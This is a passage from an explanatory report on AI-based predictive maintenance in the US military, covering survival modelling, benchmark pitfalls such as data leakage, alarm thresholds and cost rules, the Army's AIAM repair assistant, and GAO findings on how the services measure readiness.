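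A survival model uses both kinds of record correctly. Each failure enters the calculation at its exact age, and each early removal enters as a part that survived at least that long. If the analyst already knows that β is 3, the estimate of the scale is simple:

η = cube root of (sum of the cubes of all 100 ages ÷ number of failures)

For these records it comes to about 1,985 hours, very close to the true 2,000.

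The analyst won't usually know β, though, and the records contain nothing about parts older than 1,000 hours. From the same twelve failures, the estimated chance of failure between 1,500 and 1,550 hours would be 1.9 per cent if β were 2 and 8.7 per cent if it were 4. Twelve failures are too few to distinguish these values of β reliably, so a force that wants to extend a part's life to 1,500 hours should do so in steps and examine the parts it removes.

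The calculation also assumes that mechanics removed the 88 parts for reasons unrelated to their condition. If they removed the ones that looked worn, the parts left in service were in better condition, and the calculation will overestimate how long the part lasts. Predictive maintenance increases this error because it aims to remove parts that are about to fail. In 2022 GAO found that the services did not yet regularly replace parts based on forecasts, so their records at that point mostly showed parts replaced on fixed schedules or after breakdowns.

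Engineering knowledge can partly make up for a shortage of recorded failures. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, built their method for the Scania trucks on the assumption that wear never decreases. They report lower costs than earlier methods on the same data. The assumption is reasonable for a part that nobody services, but cleaning or repair can improve a worn part's condition.

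### When the climate or the mission changes

A forecast based on past records assumes that future conditions will be similar. Suppose a squadron moves to a desert, where dust cuts η from 2,000 hours to 1,500. A part with 1,500 hours of desert service has a 9.8 per cent chance of failing in the next 50 hours, but a model trained on records from the old base still gives 4.3 per cent. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, warns that historical data can "lack imagination" about new conditions.

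The compressor study shows how this can happen in a complicated model. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on two compressors from a single aircraft and applied it to one in a different position on another aircraft. That compressor lasted about 70 per cent longer than the first two. The model's average error was 1,952 hours when it was given information on how far along a typical life the compressor was, compared with 1,730 hours without it. This information improved predictions for compressors that lasted about as long as those in the training data, but made them worse for others. Estimating each compressor's lifespan from its own early wear cut the error to 1,149 hours.

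Retraining a forecasting model on data from new conditions helps, but those conditions have to last long enough to produce the data. Until then, a planner can widen the safety margins and rely more on physics-based models and inspections.

### NASA's simulated engines

Much of the research on remaining life uses data from C-MAPSS, NASA's simulator of a large turbofan engine. Researchers change the settings for the airflow and efficiency of the engine's parts to produce complete histories of engines wearing out and failing. Since 2008, these histories have let researchers test their methods on the same data without needing airlines' private records.

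Cheng and Miao (2026) explain in *CruiseBench* that C-MAPSS data differ from a real flight because they contain one snapshot per flight, with no separate readings for climb, cruise and descent. A newer version, N-CMAPSS, covers whole flights using recorded flight profiles, but the engines and their wear are still simulated.

Failures are harder to forecast in real fleets than in simulated ones. Every simulated engine in the training data runs to failure, so there is no censoring unless researchers add it. Wear is also clear in the simulated readings, whereas on the airliner compressors it was hard to separate from ordinary variation in flight. Simulated engines under the same conditions wear out at broadly similar rates, but Zhang and colleagues point out that in a real fleet, the longest-lived parts of one design can last three or four times as long as the shortest-lived.

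The usual scoring rules also make forecasts look more accurate than a planner would find them. Many C-MAPSS studies cap the remaining life at 125 flights, because wear is hard to see early on. A model that predicts 125 flights for an engine with 200 left therefore gets a perfect score, despite being off by 75. In Cheng and Miao's own test on N-CMAPSS, the best model had a typical error of about 3.5 flights, but the caps were between 28 and 43 flights. That is a good result near the end of an engine's life, but it is little evidence of how accurate forecasts made a year ahead would be.

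Published scores are hard to compare with each other. The N-CMAPSS studies that Cheng and Miao reviewed used different sets of engines and different caps, and some kept every reading while others kept one in a thousand. Titles can also be misleading. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) is about "combat aircraft engines", but it uses simulated combat stress.

C-MAPSS is still useful for testing whether a new method works at all, because a method that fails on clean, complete data is unlikely to do better on a squadron's records.

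### Tests on real equipment

In *Pneuma*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest public test on airliners. It covers 71,451 flights by four types of Airbus and Boeing aircraft between December 2021 and June 2026. The researchers looked for nine kinds of fault in the system that supplies compressed air to the cabin, and used maintenance logs to date each fault. They labelled the 100 flights before a fault as "warning" flights and compared them with flights well away from any fault.

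Each model ranked the flights from most to least suspicious. The researchers went down each list until they had found a tenth of the warning flights, then calculated what share of the flights counted so far were warning flights. The best model trained on labelled faults averaged 60 per cent. The best anomaly detector averaged 23 per cent, which is barely better than chance, since about 19 per cent of all flights in the data were warning flights.

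An airline would probably see worse results. If only one flight in a hundred were a warning flight, about 6 per cent of the warnings from a model with the same error rates would be correct, instead of 60 per cent. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers split the flights before each fault by date, so the models had already trained on earlier flights leading up to the same fault. The results don't show how well the models would detect a fault on an aircraft that wasn't in their training data.

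*Pneuma* also tested how well models predict a healthy system's next readings. A simple linear model, trained on each data set, beat every foundation model overall. The foundation models came close even though they had only five earlier flights to work from, but an airline with plenty of its own data may not need a foundation model.

A foundation model did better on other equipment. El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, used sensor records and repair logs from two types of Nokia device. They left the model, Chronos-2, unchanged and trained a small network to turn its output into days of remaining life. The average error was 44 days on the first device, against 88 for the best conventional method, and 64 days on the second, against 95.

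Those gains are large, but the study left out readings with no later repair on record. This excluded devices that were still working when the records ended, which are likely to include the most durable ones. The forecasts may therefore be too pessimistic for a whole fleet, and the reported errors wouldn't show this because they don't cover the excluded devices.

The fullest version of the compressor study had complete records for 18 units. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 17, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each unit. A baseline that assumed a typical lifespan was wrong by 1,276 flight hours on average. The version of the model that estimated each unit's lifespan from its early wear was wrong by 412. For three units the error was still between 877 and 1,283 hours, because their early readings showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest treating forecasts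 as unreliable when such a trend is missing.

The 412 hours should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the model estimates what fraction of a compressor's life is left, and the researchers converted this into hours using the compressor's actual lifespan, which nobody would know in advance. Second, the study calls its 18 histories "run-to-failure" records, but all of them ended in planned removals. The model was therefore forecasting when an airline would remove a compressor, which may be well before it would have failed.

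The most relevant test for military aircraft is older. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, looked at the spare parts that US Air Force units take on deployment to last them 30 days. The existing software predicts failures with a Poisson distribution (Aerospace & Defense Technology, 2024), which assumes that they happen independently at a steady average rate. If a base averages two failures of a part every 30 days, the formula gives about a 5 per cent chance of five or more, in which case four spares would not be enough.

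The RAND team tested machine-learning models against this software on past records from the A-10C attack aircraft. The existing forecasts were poor for many parts, and the AI model was more accurate and much more cost-effective. But when the team updated the old method with recent data, it performed nearly as well as the AI model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using current records, which a force could do without AI. Neither approach solved the problem of rare failures, and the team doubted that peacetime records would adequately predict wartime demand.

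The Air Force is still cautious about these tools. In the summer of 2026, officials said most of its AI maintenance work was still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Reliability software built on past maintenance data is further along. John Sneden, who oversees the service's engines, told McDonald that his office uses it for equipment such as the J85, T56 and F100 engines (*USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*, 2026). DefenseScoop describes the F100 as a later addition.

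### Checking a forecast before trusting it

How researchers divide their data between training and testing can affect the score more than the model does. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with bearing data from NASA. The model had to sort readings into four classes, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. When the researchers cut the record into overlapping stretches and divided these at random, the model scored 99.9 per cent. Almost every test stretch had a near-copy in the training data, so the model could succeed by memorising. When they instead divided the individual readings at random before cutting the record, which destroyed the patterns over time, the same model scored 21.7 per cent. A third method kept long blocks together, but scores swung between 0 and 65 per cent because there were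 too few blocks to show how good the model was.

To avoid this problem, an evaluator should split the data by vehicle and by date. With 60 aircraft and records from 2019 to 2025, the evaluator could train the model on 45 aircraft using records up to the end of 2023, then test it on the other 15 using records from 2024 and 2025. The model then can't rely on recognising individual aircraft or use later records to predict earlier failures. If the force plans to use the model at a new base or on a new variant, the evaluator should also keep one base or variant out of the training data and test the model on it.

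The model should also have only the information that would have been available on the day of each forecast. If repair records usually arrive three weeks late, the test should include that delay. Later information can leak into a test in subtle ways. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) adjusts each engine's readings using the first fifth of its life, which is 40 flights for an engine that lasts 200 and 60 for one that lasts 300. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can know which applies while the engine is still running.

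Evaluators should keep the test data out of every decision about the model, including how to clean the readings and where to set an alarm. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a general guide, describes reusing a test set as a form of data leakage. If a team tries fifty versions on the same test set and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

The last check is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match what happens. The evaluator groups forecasts by the probability they gave and counts the failures in each group. These figures are invented:

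| Stated chance of failure within 50 hours | Number of forecasts | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2,000 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 per cent | 400 | 20 | 41 |
| 20 per cent | 50 | 10 | 19 |

This model is about right for low-risk parts but understates the risk of failure for the others by roughly half. That error is unlikely to be due to chance if each forecast concerns a different part. The 400 forecasts would be much weaker evidence if they came from only ten parts.

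The equivalent check for estimates of remaining life is whether a 95 per cent range contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time. In three of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ranges did so 93.2, 97.1 and 94.8 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging, but each test followed a single compressor. Reliable ranges let planners treat two parts with the same estimated life differently when one estimate is less certain. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) proposes an extra inspection whenever the uncertainty exceeds 15 per cent of the predicted life.

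A good model has to be calibrated and also give higher probabilities to the pumps that go on to fail. If 4 per cent of a fleet's pumps fail each month, a model that gives every pump a 4 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but a mechanic can't use it to decide which pump to replace.

Forecasts become harder to check once mechanics act on them, because a part they replace can no longer fail. It therefore makes sense to record a new model's forecasts for a few months before showing them to mechanics, who meanwhile follow their existing rules.

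## Deciding when to act on a warning

Lieutenant General William Swan, who oversees Marine Corps aviation, told reporters in April 2026 that the Marines want to forecast when parts will break "to a probability". "If it's 90% or so," Swan added, "that's good enough for me." DefenseScoop reported the remark without a definition of the figure, which could mean at least four things:

| Meaning of "90 per cent" | If 10 of 1,000 parts will fail this month |
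|---|---|
| Share of failing parts that trigger a warning | Nine failures come with a warning, but there could be any number of false alarms |
| Share of warnings that are correct | One warning in ten is false, but most failures could come without a warning |
| Share of all parts classified correctly | The software misclassifies 100 parts, while software that never gave a warning would score 99 per cent |
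| Chance of failure at which mechanics replace a part | Mechanics leave a part in place even if it has an 89 per cent chance of failing |

Swan's wording is closest to the last meaning, though he may only have meant that he doesn't expect perfect forecasts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of the parts that will fail and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones, so its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. Of the 1,000 parts in the table, it flags nine of the ten that will fail and 99 of the 990 that won't. Only nine of those 108 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are correct.

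Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent leaves about ten false alarms, so roughly half of the warnings are right. For nine warnings in ten to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one sound part in a thousand.

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common failures are, as with the vibration alert described earlier. In a worn-out fleet where 100 of the 1,000 parts will fail, half of the original detector's alarms would be right. A buyer who hears that most of a product's warnings are valid should therefore ask how common failures were in the fleet those warnings came from.

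### When a replacement is worth its cost

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Let R be the cost of replacing a part now, F the cost of a failure, and p the chance that the part fails before the next opportunity to replace it. Replacing the part costs R. Waiting costs F if the part fails and nothing if it doesn't, which averages p × F. Replacing is cheaper when p × F is greater than R, so the rule is:

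replace if p > R ÷ F

*A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) explains this rule and traces it to earlier research. If a replacement costs $20,000 and a failure costs $400,000, the threshold for replacing the part is a 5 per cent chance of failure. A mechanic who waited for 90 per cent could leave in place a part with an 89 per cent chance of failing, accepting an average loss of $356,000 to avoid spending $20,000.

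The first detector's alarms are correct about 8 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold. Replacing all 108 parts would cost $2.16 million and prevent nine failures that would have cost $3.6 million. Inspecting the parts first would usually be better still. If a $1,000 check could reliably identify the nine bad parts, the force would spend $108,000 on checks and $180,000 on replacements, or $288,000 in total.

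The threshold should be much lower for a part whose failure is dangerous. If a failure could destroy a $40 million aircraft, a $20,000 replacement is worth making at a 0.05 per cent chance of failure, even before counting the lives of the crew. Swan wanted forecasts in order to change a part before a pilot has to declare an emergency, which is a reason to act well below 90 per cent. A 90 per cent threshold makes sense only when a failure costs little more than a planned replacement, as with a cabin lamp that costs $100 to replace on schedule and $111 if it fails.

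The probability also has to cover the time until the next decision. Kamariotis and colleagues consider five to ten flights a realistic gap between decisions for aircraft engines. If the risk is steady, a part with a 5 per cent chance of failing over the next four weeks has a little over a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next one. Mechanics who can reconsider every week would use the smaller figure and leave the part in place. This is a flaw in the rule, because checking more often leads mechanics to wait longer even though the part is no safer.

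### What the simple rule leaves out

The flaw arises because the rule counts the whole $20,000 as saved whenever the part survives until the next decision. In most cases the force will still have to buy the replacement later, so all it gains by waiting is a few more hours of use from the old part. Kamariotis and colleagues therefore describe the simple threshold as suboptimal. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, correct for this by including the long-run cost of the parts that will follow the present one. When age is the only evidence of risk, the corrected rule is approximately:

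replace if p > (hours until the next decision × average cost per hour) ÷ (F − R)

The average cost per hour is what the force spends on replacements and failures under the best available schedule.

If mechanics decide every 50 hours whether to replace the part from the survival-model example (β = 3, η = 2,000 hours), the simple rule would have them replace it at about 1,630 hours, when its chance of failing in the next 50 hours reaches 5 per cent. By then 42 per cent of such parts would have failed, and the average cost would be $124 per flight hour. Replacing the part at about 600 hours, when that chance is only 0.7 per cent, cuts the cost to $51. The 5 per cent rule is still correct if the aircraft will retire after the next 50 hours, because the force would then never have to buy the replacement.

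Early replacement wastes useful life, since a part that mechanics remove at 600 hours would have lasted about another 1,200 on average. If they could foresee every failure and replace each part just before it, the cost would fall to about $11 per hour. Kamariotis and colleagues propose judging forecasting software by how far the cost of the resulting decisions exceeds this ideal. This measure is more useful than the average error in hours because an error matters only if it leads someone to act too early or too late.

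Both rules assume that a spare is available. Replacing at 600 hours instead of 1,630 would use about 2.4 times as many parts, and the force may not have them. The Air Force chose components of the KC-135 tanker for predictive maintenance partly because it had enough spares, but GAO found that those spares had run out after three years. If using the last spare would ground another aircraft for 30 days at $5,000 a day, the true cost of the replacement is $170,000, and the simple threshold rises from 5 to about 43 per cent.

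Repairs can also introduce faults. A mechanic may damage a connector or fit a seal badly, or the new part may be defective. If q is the chance that a replacement causes a failure as costly as the one it was meant to prevent, the simple threshold becomes R ÷ F + q. With one such failure in 200 replacements, the threshold for the $400,000 failure rises only from 5 to 5.5 per cent. For the $40 million failure it rises from 0.05 to 0.55 per cent, and the risk of a faulty repair contributes ten times as much to that threshold as the price of the part.

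Real rates of repair-induced failure are hard to find. GAO reported that improper maintenance contributed to 49 per cent of serious Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicle accidents in fiscal years 2010 to 2019. This figure is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it isn't specific to replacements, so we can't use it as the value of q.

### From the warning to the repair

A warning that is too weak to justify removing a part may justify ordering a spare. GAO notes that spares can take anywhere from days to years to obtain. Koutas and Straub treat ordering as a separate decision, with one daily cost for storing a spare and a higher one for being without it. Ordering a day earlier adds a day of storage if the old part outlasts the delivery, and saves a day of downtime if it doesn't. This gives another simple threshold:

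order if the chance of failure before delivery > storage cost ÷ (storage cost + downtime cost)

If storage costs $100 a day and a grounded aircraft costs $10,000 a day, the unit should order a spare once the part has about a 1 per cent chance of failing before the spare could arrive.

Military supply rules can make it hard to replace a part before it fails. The services refurbish many expensive parts instead of buying new ones, so a unit generally has to hand in a broken part before it receives a replacement. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that they had arranged exceptions for pilot projects so that units could hand in working parts that the software predicted would fail soon. The Air Force was also working with the other services on rules that would let units order replacements in advance.

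The unit then needs a mechanic with time to do the work. If the warning comes early enough, a planner can add the job to an inspection that will ground the aircraft anyway. Otherwise the job competes with repairs to aircraft that are already broken. Maintainers at one site told GAO that recording predictive work separately took time away from more urgent repairs.

Saving time can also lead to staff cuts in a unit, because the services base staffing partly on maintenance hours. After one Army transport company reduced its workload, the Army had to exempt it from personnel cuts so that its mechanics could use the time on other repairs. GAO described such exemptions as temporary, and without them maintainers would have good reason to dislike a tool that saves hours.

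After the repair, an authorised person checks the work and certifies that the aircraft can fly. That person needs to know which warning prompted the repair and whether it has stopped. If the warning continues after the part is replaced, the fault may be in the sensor or in a neighbouring component. A decision to postpone the repair also needs a record, with the reason, a date for checking again and any limits on flying the aircraft in the meantime.

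Finally, the mechanic records why the part came off and what condition it was in. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022), the Pentagon had no common supply code for parts that units removed because of a predicted failure. A depot could therefore receive a working part with no sign that it might soon fail. In the worst case, the depot might test the part, find that it works and return it to stock. The Pentagon agreed to develop a code and a matching tag, and aimed to finish by December 2022.

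### Why maintainers ignore alarms or trust them too much

A good warning system can look useless to the people who act on it. If mechanics replaced every part that the first detector flagged, they would remove 108 working parts in a month. Nine of those would have failed, but nobody could tell which nine by watching them run. The only failure that month would be a tenth bad part, which the detector missed. To the mechanics, the software would seem to have raised 108 false alarms and missed the one real failure, although it prevented nine of the ten failures.

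Swan told DefenseScoop that a unit normally removes a part because it is broken, and the supplier confirms this on a test bench. When a unit removes a part early because of a warning, the bench test may show only that the part still works. That result is consistent with both a false alarm and a correct warning that came before the part failed. To tell them apart, engineers can dismantle a sample of the removed parts and look for damage, or run some on a test rig until they fail. Both methods cost money and use up parts that a depot could have refurbished, so it makes sense to use them mainly in the first months of a new system.

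An Air Force official told the Inspector General that moving from "fly to fail" to "fly to forecast" had been difficult because maintainers weren't always comfortable replacing a working part based on computer data alone. Their reluctance is reasonable if nobody has explained the threshold. If one alarm in twelve is correct, there is a 65 per cent chance that a mechanic's first five alarms will all be false. A mechanic who expected the software to be right 90 per cent of the time would then stop trusting it. Explaining in advance that most alarms will be false, and why they are still worth checking, would give mechanics less reason to lose trust. The Navy's coaching aboard the USS Mason may have helped in this way, but the Navy corrected the algorithms at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

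A 2023 crash shows the danger of explaining away a warning, though it involved aircrew rather than maintainers. That November, a US Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima and killed all eight people aboard, after a detector in the gearbox had repeatedly found metal chips in the oil. *Gearbox, Crew Blamed for Deadly Japan Osprey Crash* (2024) quotes Lieutenant General Michael Conley as saying that gearboxes produce chips in normal use, and that the first five alarms meant the detector had found a chip and burned it off.

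The sixth warning meant that the detector could no longer burn off the chips, and the instruction changed from landing as soon as practical to landing as soon as possible. ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot’s decision* reports that three minutes before the crash, a final message indicated that the chip detector had failed. A gear had in fact cracked, but the pilot now assumed that a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings, and he told the crew that he was no longer worried.

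Conley confirmed that the pilots had followed their training by reading the checklists and looking for other signs of trouble. The old procedure gave them considerable discretion over how to respond to a warning that was usually harmless. Afterwards, Air Force Special Operations Command changed its guidance so that crews should land as soon as practical after one chip burn and as soon as possible after two. The lower threshold will cause more unnecessary landings, but they are a minor harm compared with losing an aircraft and its crew.

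Maintainers can also trust a system too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lead a mechanic to replace whichever part the software names without looking for another cause, or to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a part is sound. In the example, a part with no alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of failing that month. That is reassuring for an ordinary part but above the 0.05 per cent threshold for the $40 million failure, so the dangerous part would still need its scheduled inspections. Officials told GAO that it was especially important to keep doing preventive work on safety-critical parts, and that anyone extending an inspection interval had to be sure of the analysis.

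The two audits contain much more evidence of maintainers doubting predictions than of them trusting predictions too readily. This may be because the services had rarely let predictions replace scheduled work. Over-trust could become more common as the tools improve, since people get less practice at catching errors when errors are rare.

### The Army's AI repair assistant

Once mechanics decide to act, they need to know how to find and fix the fault. To help with this, the Army is testing Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), a language model, which is software that generates text in reply to questions. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Army had digitised between 200 and 250 of its thousands of technical manuals for AIAM, and about 4,000 users had given feedback. Most of them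 asked for more equipment or for changes to the procedures.

To use the Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance (AIAM) tool, a soldier identifies the equipment by its stock number and describes the problem, in as few words as "screen broke" (Chmielewski and Murphy, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing*). AIAM finds the relevant manual and gives steps for diagnosing and repairing the fault. If those steps don't work, it passes the request to a civilian expert, who can see the earlier exchange and help remotely. If remote help fails too, someone travels to the unit.

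Early versions often produced hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Colonel Cory Armstead, an officer in the command that developed AIAM, told Lawrence that the team had at first put a publication and an AI model together and started asking questions. After several attempts, the team made the software search the digitised manuals and draw its answers from them. With this method, known as retrieval, a model has less need to rely on what it learned in training. If the tool shows its source, a mechanic can also check the answer against the original page.

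A tool that retrieves text from manuals can still give wrong answers. It may find the page for a different version of the equipment or leave out a condition that matters, or the manual itself may be wrong. In *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers*, an Army article, Chmielewski (2026) expects user reports to help the Army find errors that have been in its manuals for decades. A tool that draws on those manuals can't be accurate every time, although Chmielewski credits human oversight with keeping it "100 percent accurate".

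The Army has published enthusiastic comments from soldiers and developers, but these accounts include no error rate or comparison of repair times with and without AIAM. The first unit test lasted six days and covered generators, a battlefield communications system and command software. The developers fixed the bugs they noticed within a day and added 22 features. This shows that they respond quickly to users, but not how often soldiers received a wrong answer and failed to notice. A better test would use several hundred faults whose causes experts already know. Even if AIAM answered correctly on 300 out of 300 faults, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent.

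Soldiers can record a fault in AIAM, but their supervisors decide what level of repair it needs. The tool can fill in an inspection form, and the soldier can edit it. Chmielewski (2026), in *AIAM well underway with capabilities on full display*, adds that a supervisor must approve a report on equipment readiness before it goes to the Army's main logistics system. These human checks are important, and they work best when the supervisor examines the equipment or the manual. A supervisor who reads only AIAM's summary may approve a mistake that is fluently worded.

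AIAM also lets supply clerks see what is in stock and use collected maintenance requests to order parts through the logistics system. This could shorten the delay between diagnosing a fault and repairing it, even if the software never predicts anything.

AIAM currently helps soldiers with inspections and with faults they have already noticed. It does not yet forecast failures, but Armstead told Lawrence that the team wants it to help soldiers predict repairs and plan maintenance periods.

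## Judging whether predictive maintenance has improved readiness

The Pentagon has told the services to adopt predictive maintenance since 2002. In 2007 it instructed each service to use the method wherever it was feasible and beneficial and to name one office to lead the work, and in 2020 it required the services to fund it. A 2022 GAO review found that no service had fully adopted predictive maintenance on any of the weapons examined. The review excluded uncrewed systems, the F-35, and weapons still in development.

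By early 2022 the Army had fitted sensors to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters and at least 65 per cent of its Chinooks, but it did not regularly rely on forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any of its aircraft. Some Army officials still considered predictive maintenance somewhat experimental. The Navy had tested how a crew responds to maintenance prompts on only one ship, the USS Mason.

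The services told GAO that divided responsibility was part of the problem. Army officials called their effort fragmented and under-resourced. The Air Force office that promoted predictive maintenance could buy some equipment for it but had no authority to increase the supply of spare parts.

### The successes that the services reported

All four services gave GAO examples of good results, besides individual rescues such as the Apache gearbox.

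| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million avoided and 5,324 maintenance hours freed over six years |
| Army Chinook helicopters | $24 million avoided and 6,237 hours freed |
| About 2,500 Army trucks and other wheeled vehicles | $24 million avoided over six years |
| Marine Corps amphibious vehicles | 32 per cent less downtime, 69 per cent fewer maintenance hours and 6 per cent more availability after 18 months |
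| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | $100 million avoided over five years by changing maintenance intervals |
| Navy F/A-18s and related jets | $110 million avoided on about 400 aircraft, and about 80 per cent fewer physiological episodes |
| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million avoided in two years |
| Eight Air Force C-5 transports | $1.2 million and 84 hours of unscheduled work avoided in under two years |

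The dollar figures are estimates of what a service would have spent without predictive maintenance, so nobody can check them against the accounts. They also seem to cover different things. The Black Hawk savings come to about $40,000 for each maintenance hour freed, and the Chinook savings to less than $4,000. Labour alone can't account for $40,000 an hour, so the Black Hawk total must include something else, perhaps parts or avoided accidents.

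Even if every estimate is right, the savings are small for a force of this size. The dollar figures in the table add up to about $480 million over periods of up to six years, while the Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year on weapons maintenance. Programmes on this scale could be well worth their cost without visibly changing the readiness of a whole service.

Some of the gains came from doing less routine work, not from predicting failures. An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in one year by adjusting the schedule for jobs such as oil changes, more than the Army reported saving on its Black Hawks over six years. The Marines cut redundant preventive tasks on their amphibious vehicles, which would reduce maintenance hours even if the software never detected a fault.

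The fall in physiological episodes is the most striking result, because it concerns pilots' safety rather than an estimated cost. The Navy introduced its Hornet Health Assessment and Readiness Tool in 2019, after episodes had risen steeply. When a service acts because a problem has become unusually bad, the problem often eases somewhat anyway, and any other safety measures from the same years would have helped too. The tool probably contributed to the fall, but the 80 per cent figure doesn't show how much.

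The services also chose which examples to give, so a programme that caught three faults and raised two hundred false alarms could report only the three successes. Officials acknowledged to GAO that their examples came from limited experience, and Army aircraft officials said they had neither a specific metric nor enough historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

The Navy had gone furthest in setting measures, but the ones it had in 2022 were weak. It aimed to cut the reactive share of F/A-18 maintenance from 40 to 20 per cent by fiscal year 2025, and the destroyers' share from 55 to 38 per cent. The reactive share can fall even if just as many parts break. Suppose mechanics work 100 hours, 40 of them on reactive work. If they add 100 hours of predictive work and the reactive hours stay the same, the reactive share drops to 20 per cent, which meets the F/A-18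 target but doubles the workload. Counting breakdowns per flight hour would avoid this problem.

### What the services have done since 2022

GAO made 16 recommendations, essentially the same four for each service. By January 2026, the services had implemented nine and seven were still open, according to GAO's follow-up. GAO's web page showed no further changes in August.

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
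|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one body in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write a full implementation plan | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set metrics and goals for results | Open | Open | Done | Open |
| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

Six of the seven open recommendations are about measuring or monitoring results. The services have therefore planned and organised the expansion of predictive maintenance before most of them can tell whether it works. The seventh concerns the Marine Corps' implementation plan. The Department of the Navy, which includes the Marines, objected that not every weapon is suitable for predictive maintenance. This is a reasonable argument against using it everywhere, but the services would also need to measure results to find out which weapons are suitable.

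The Navy now has better measures than the shares it used in 2022, including scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. In April 2025 it issued guidance for reporting its metrics every year, and it has built a dashboard to display them. GAO marks a recommendation as implemented when a service has set up the procedure, so the Navy's two implemented recommendations show only that it can now track results, whether or not those results are good.

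The Army treats predictive maintenance as part of "predictive logistics". In May 2024 it told GAO that its first formal predictive maintenance programmes might be available in fiscal year 2027, and that it would work out its metrics through experiments, perhaps also in 2027. Choosing metrics this way is risky because people who have already seen the results may favour the measures on which the tool did well.

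In 2022 the Air Force began to assess whether predictive maintenance had changed readiness on the KC-135, B-1 and C-5. One metric it was considering was the number of parts removed in response to the software's predictions. This measures how often mechanics act on the predictions, so a tool that produces many false alarms could still score highly. The Air Force expected to finish its metrics by December 2025 and its monitoring procedures by June 2026, but had given GAO no update by January 2026.

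### The Marine Corps and the Osprey tool

The U.S. Marine Corps' *2026 Marine Corps Aviation Plan* (2026) lists predictive maintenance among its main AI projects, along with supply and operations planning. According to Defense.info's *Transforming Marine Aviation Sustainment*, the plan also says that Marine aviation "remains reactive in maintenance, supply, and operations planning".

The Marines planned to give the Maintenance Assessment Tool to a unit at Yuma in the summer of 2026. It is supposed to forecast when parts will break, using maintenance data and information about the environment in which aircraft will operate. The aviation plan called the AI work on sustainment "isolated and underfunded", though officials told DefenseScoop in April that this was no longer true. They were still building the algorithms then, so a few months' use at one unit could show whether mechanics find the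 tool practical, but would reveal little about readiness.

In October 2026, *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates* (Seck, 2026) reported the introduction of a second tool, for the MV-22 Osprey. The tool followed questions from lawmakers about the aircraft's falling readiness. In February 2026, the chairman of the House readiness subcommittee called the trends in the Osprey's costs and mission-capable rates "particularly troubling", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lack of Readiness, Cost of Osprey Aircraft Trouble Top Lawmaker* (2026).

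The tool that Seck describes may be IRO-MX, a commercial system, but this isn't clear. In November 2025 the software company Virtualitics (2025) announced a contract to supply IRO-MX to Osprey squadrons in the 2nd Marine Aircraft Wing. A Virtualitics executive says in ExecutiveBiz that the company helps Osprey crews stay ready with "trusted AI", but this is a vendor's claim, and the contract isn't evidence that the software has improved readiness.

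The effect of any tool will be hard to judge on the Osprey, because so much else about the aircraft is changing. General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer, told Congress in April 2026 that the whole fleet had been grounded twice in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. His written statement, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Military Readiness* (Gering, 2026), lists a gearbox made of purer steel, a redesigned input quill assembly (part of the link between engine and rotor) and replacement engine housings. If the Osprey's rate rises in 2027, these repairs could be the reason.

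Groundings alone could make a useless tool look effective. Suppose a fleet is normally 60 per cent mission capable, and a three-month grounding of every aircraft lowers the annual rate to 45 per cent. The next year the rate returns to 60, and anyone comparing the two years would credit the new software with a 15-point gain.

### What the readiness rates can show

Lieutenant General Swan put Marine aviation at an average of 62 to 64 per cent mission capable in April 2026, with training squadrons lower. The latest full set of rates the Air Force has released covers fiscal year 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leaders*.

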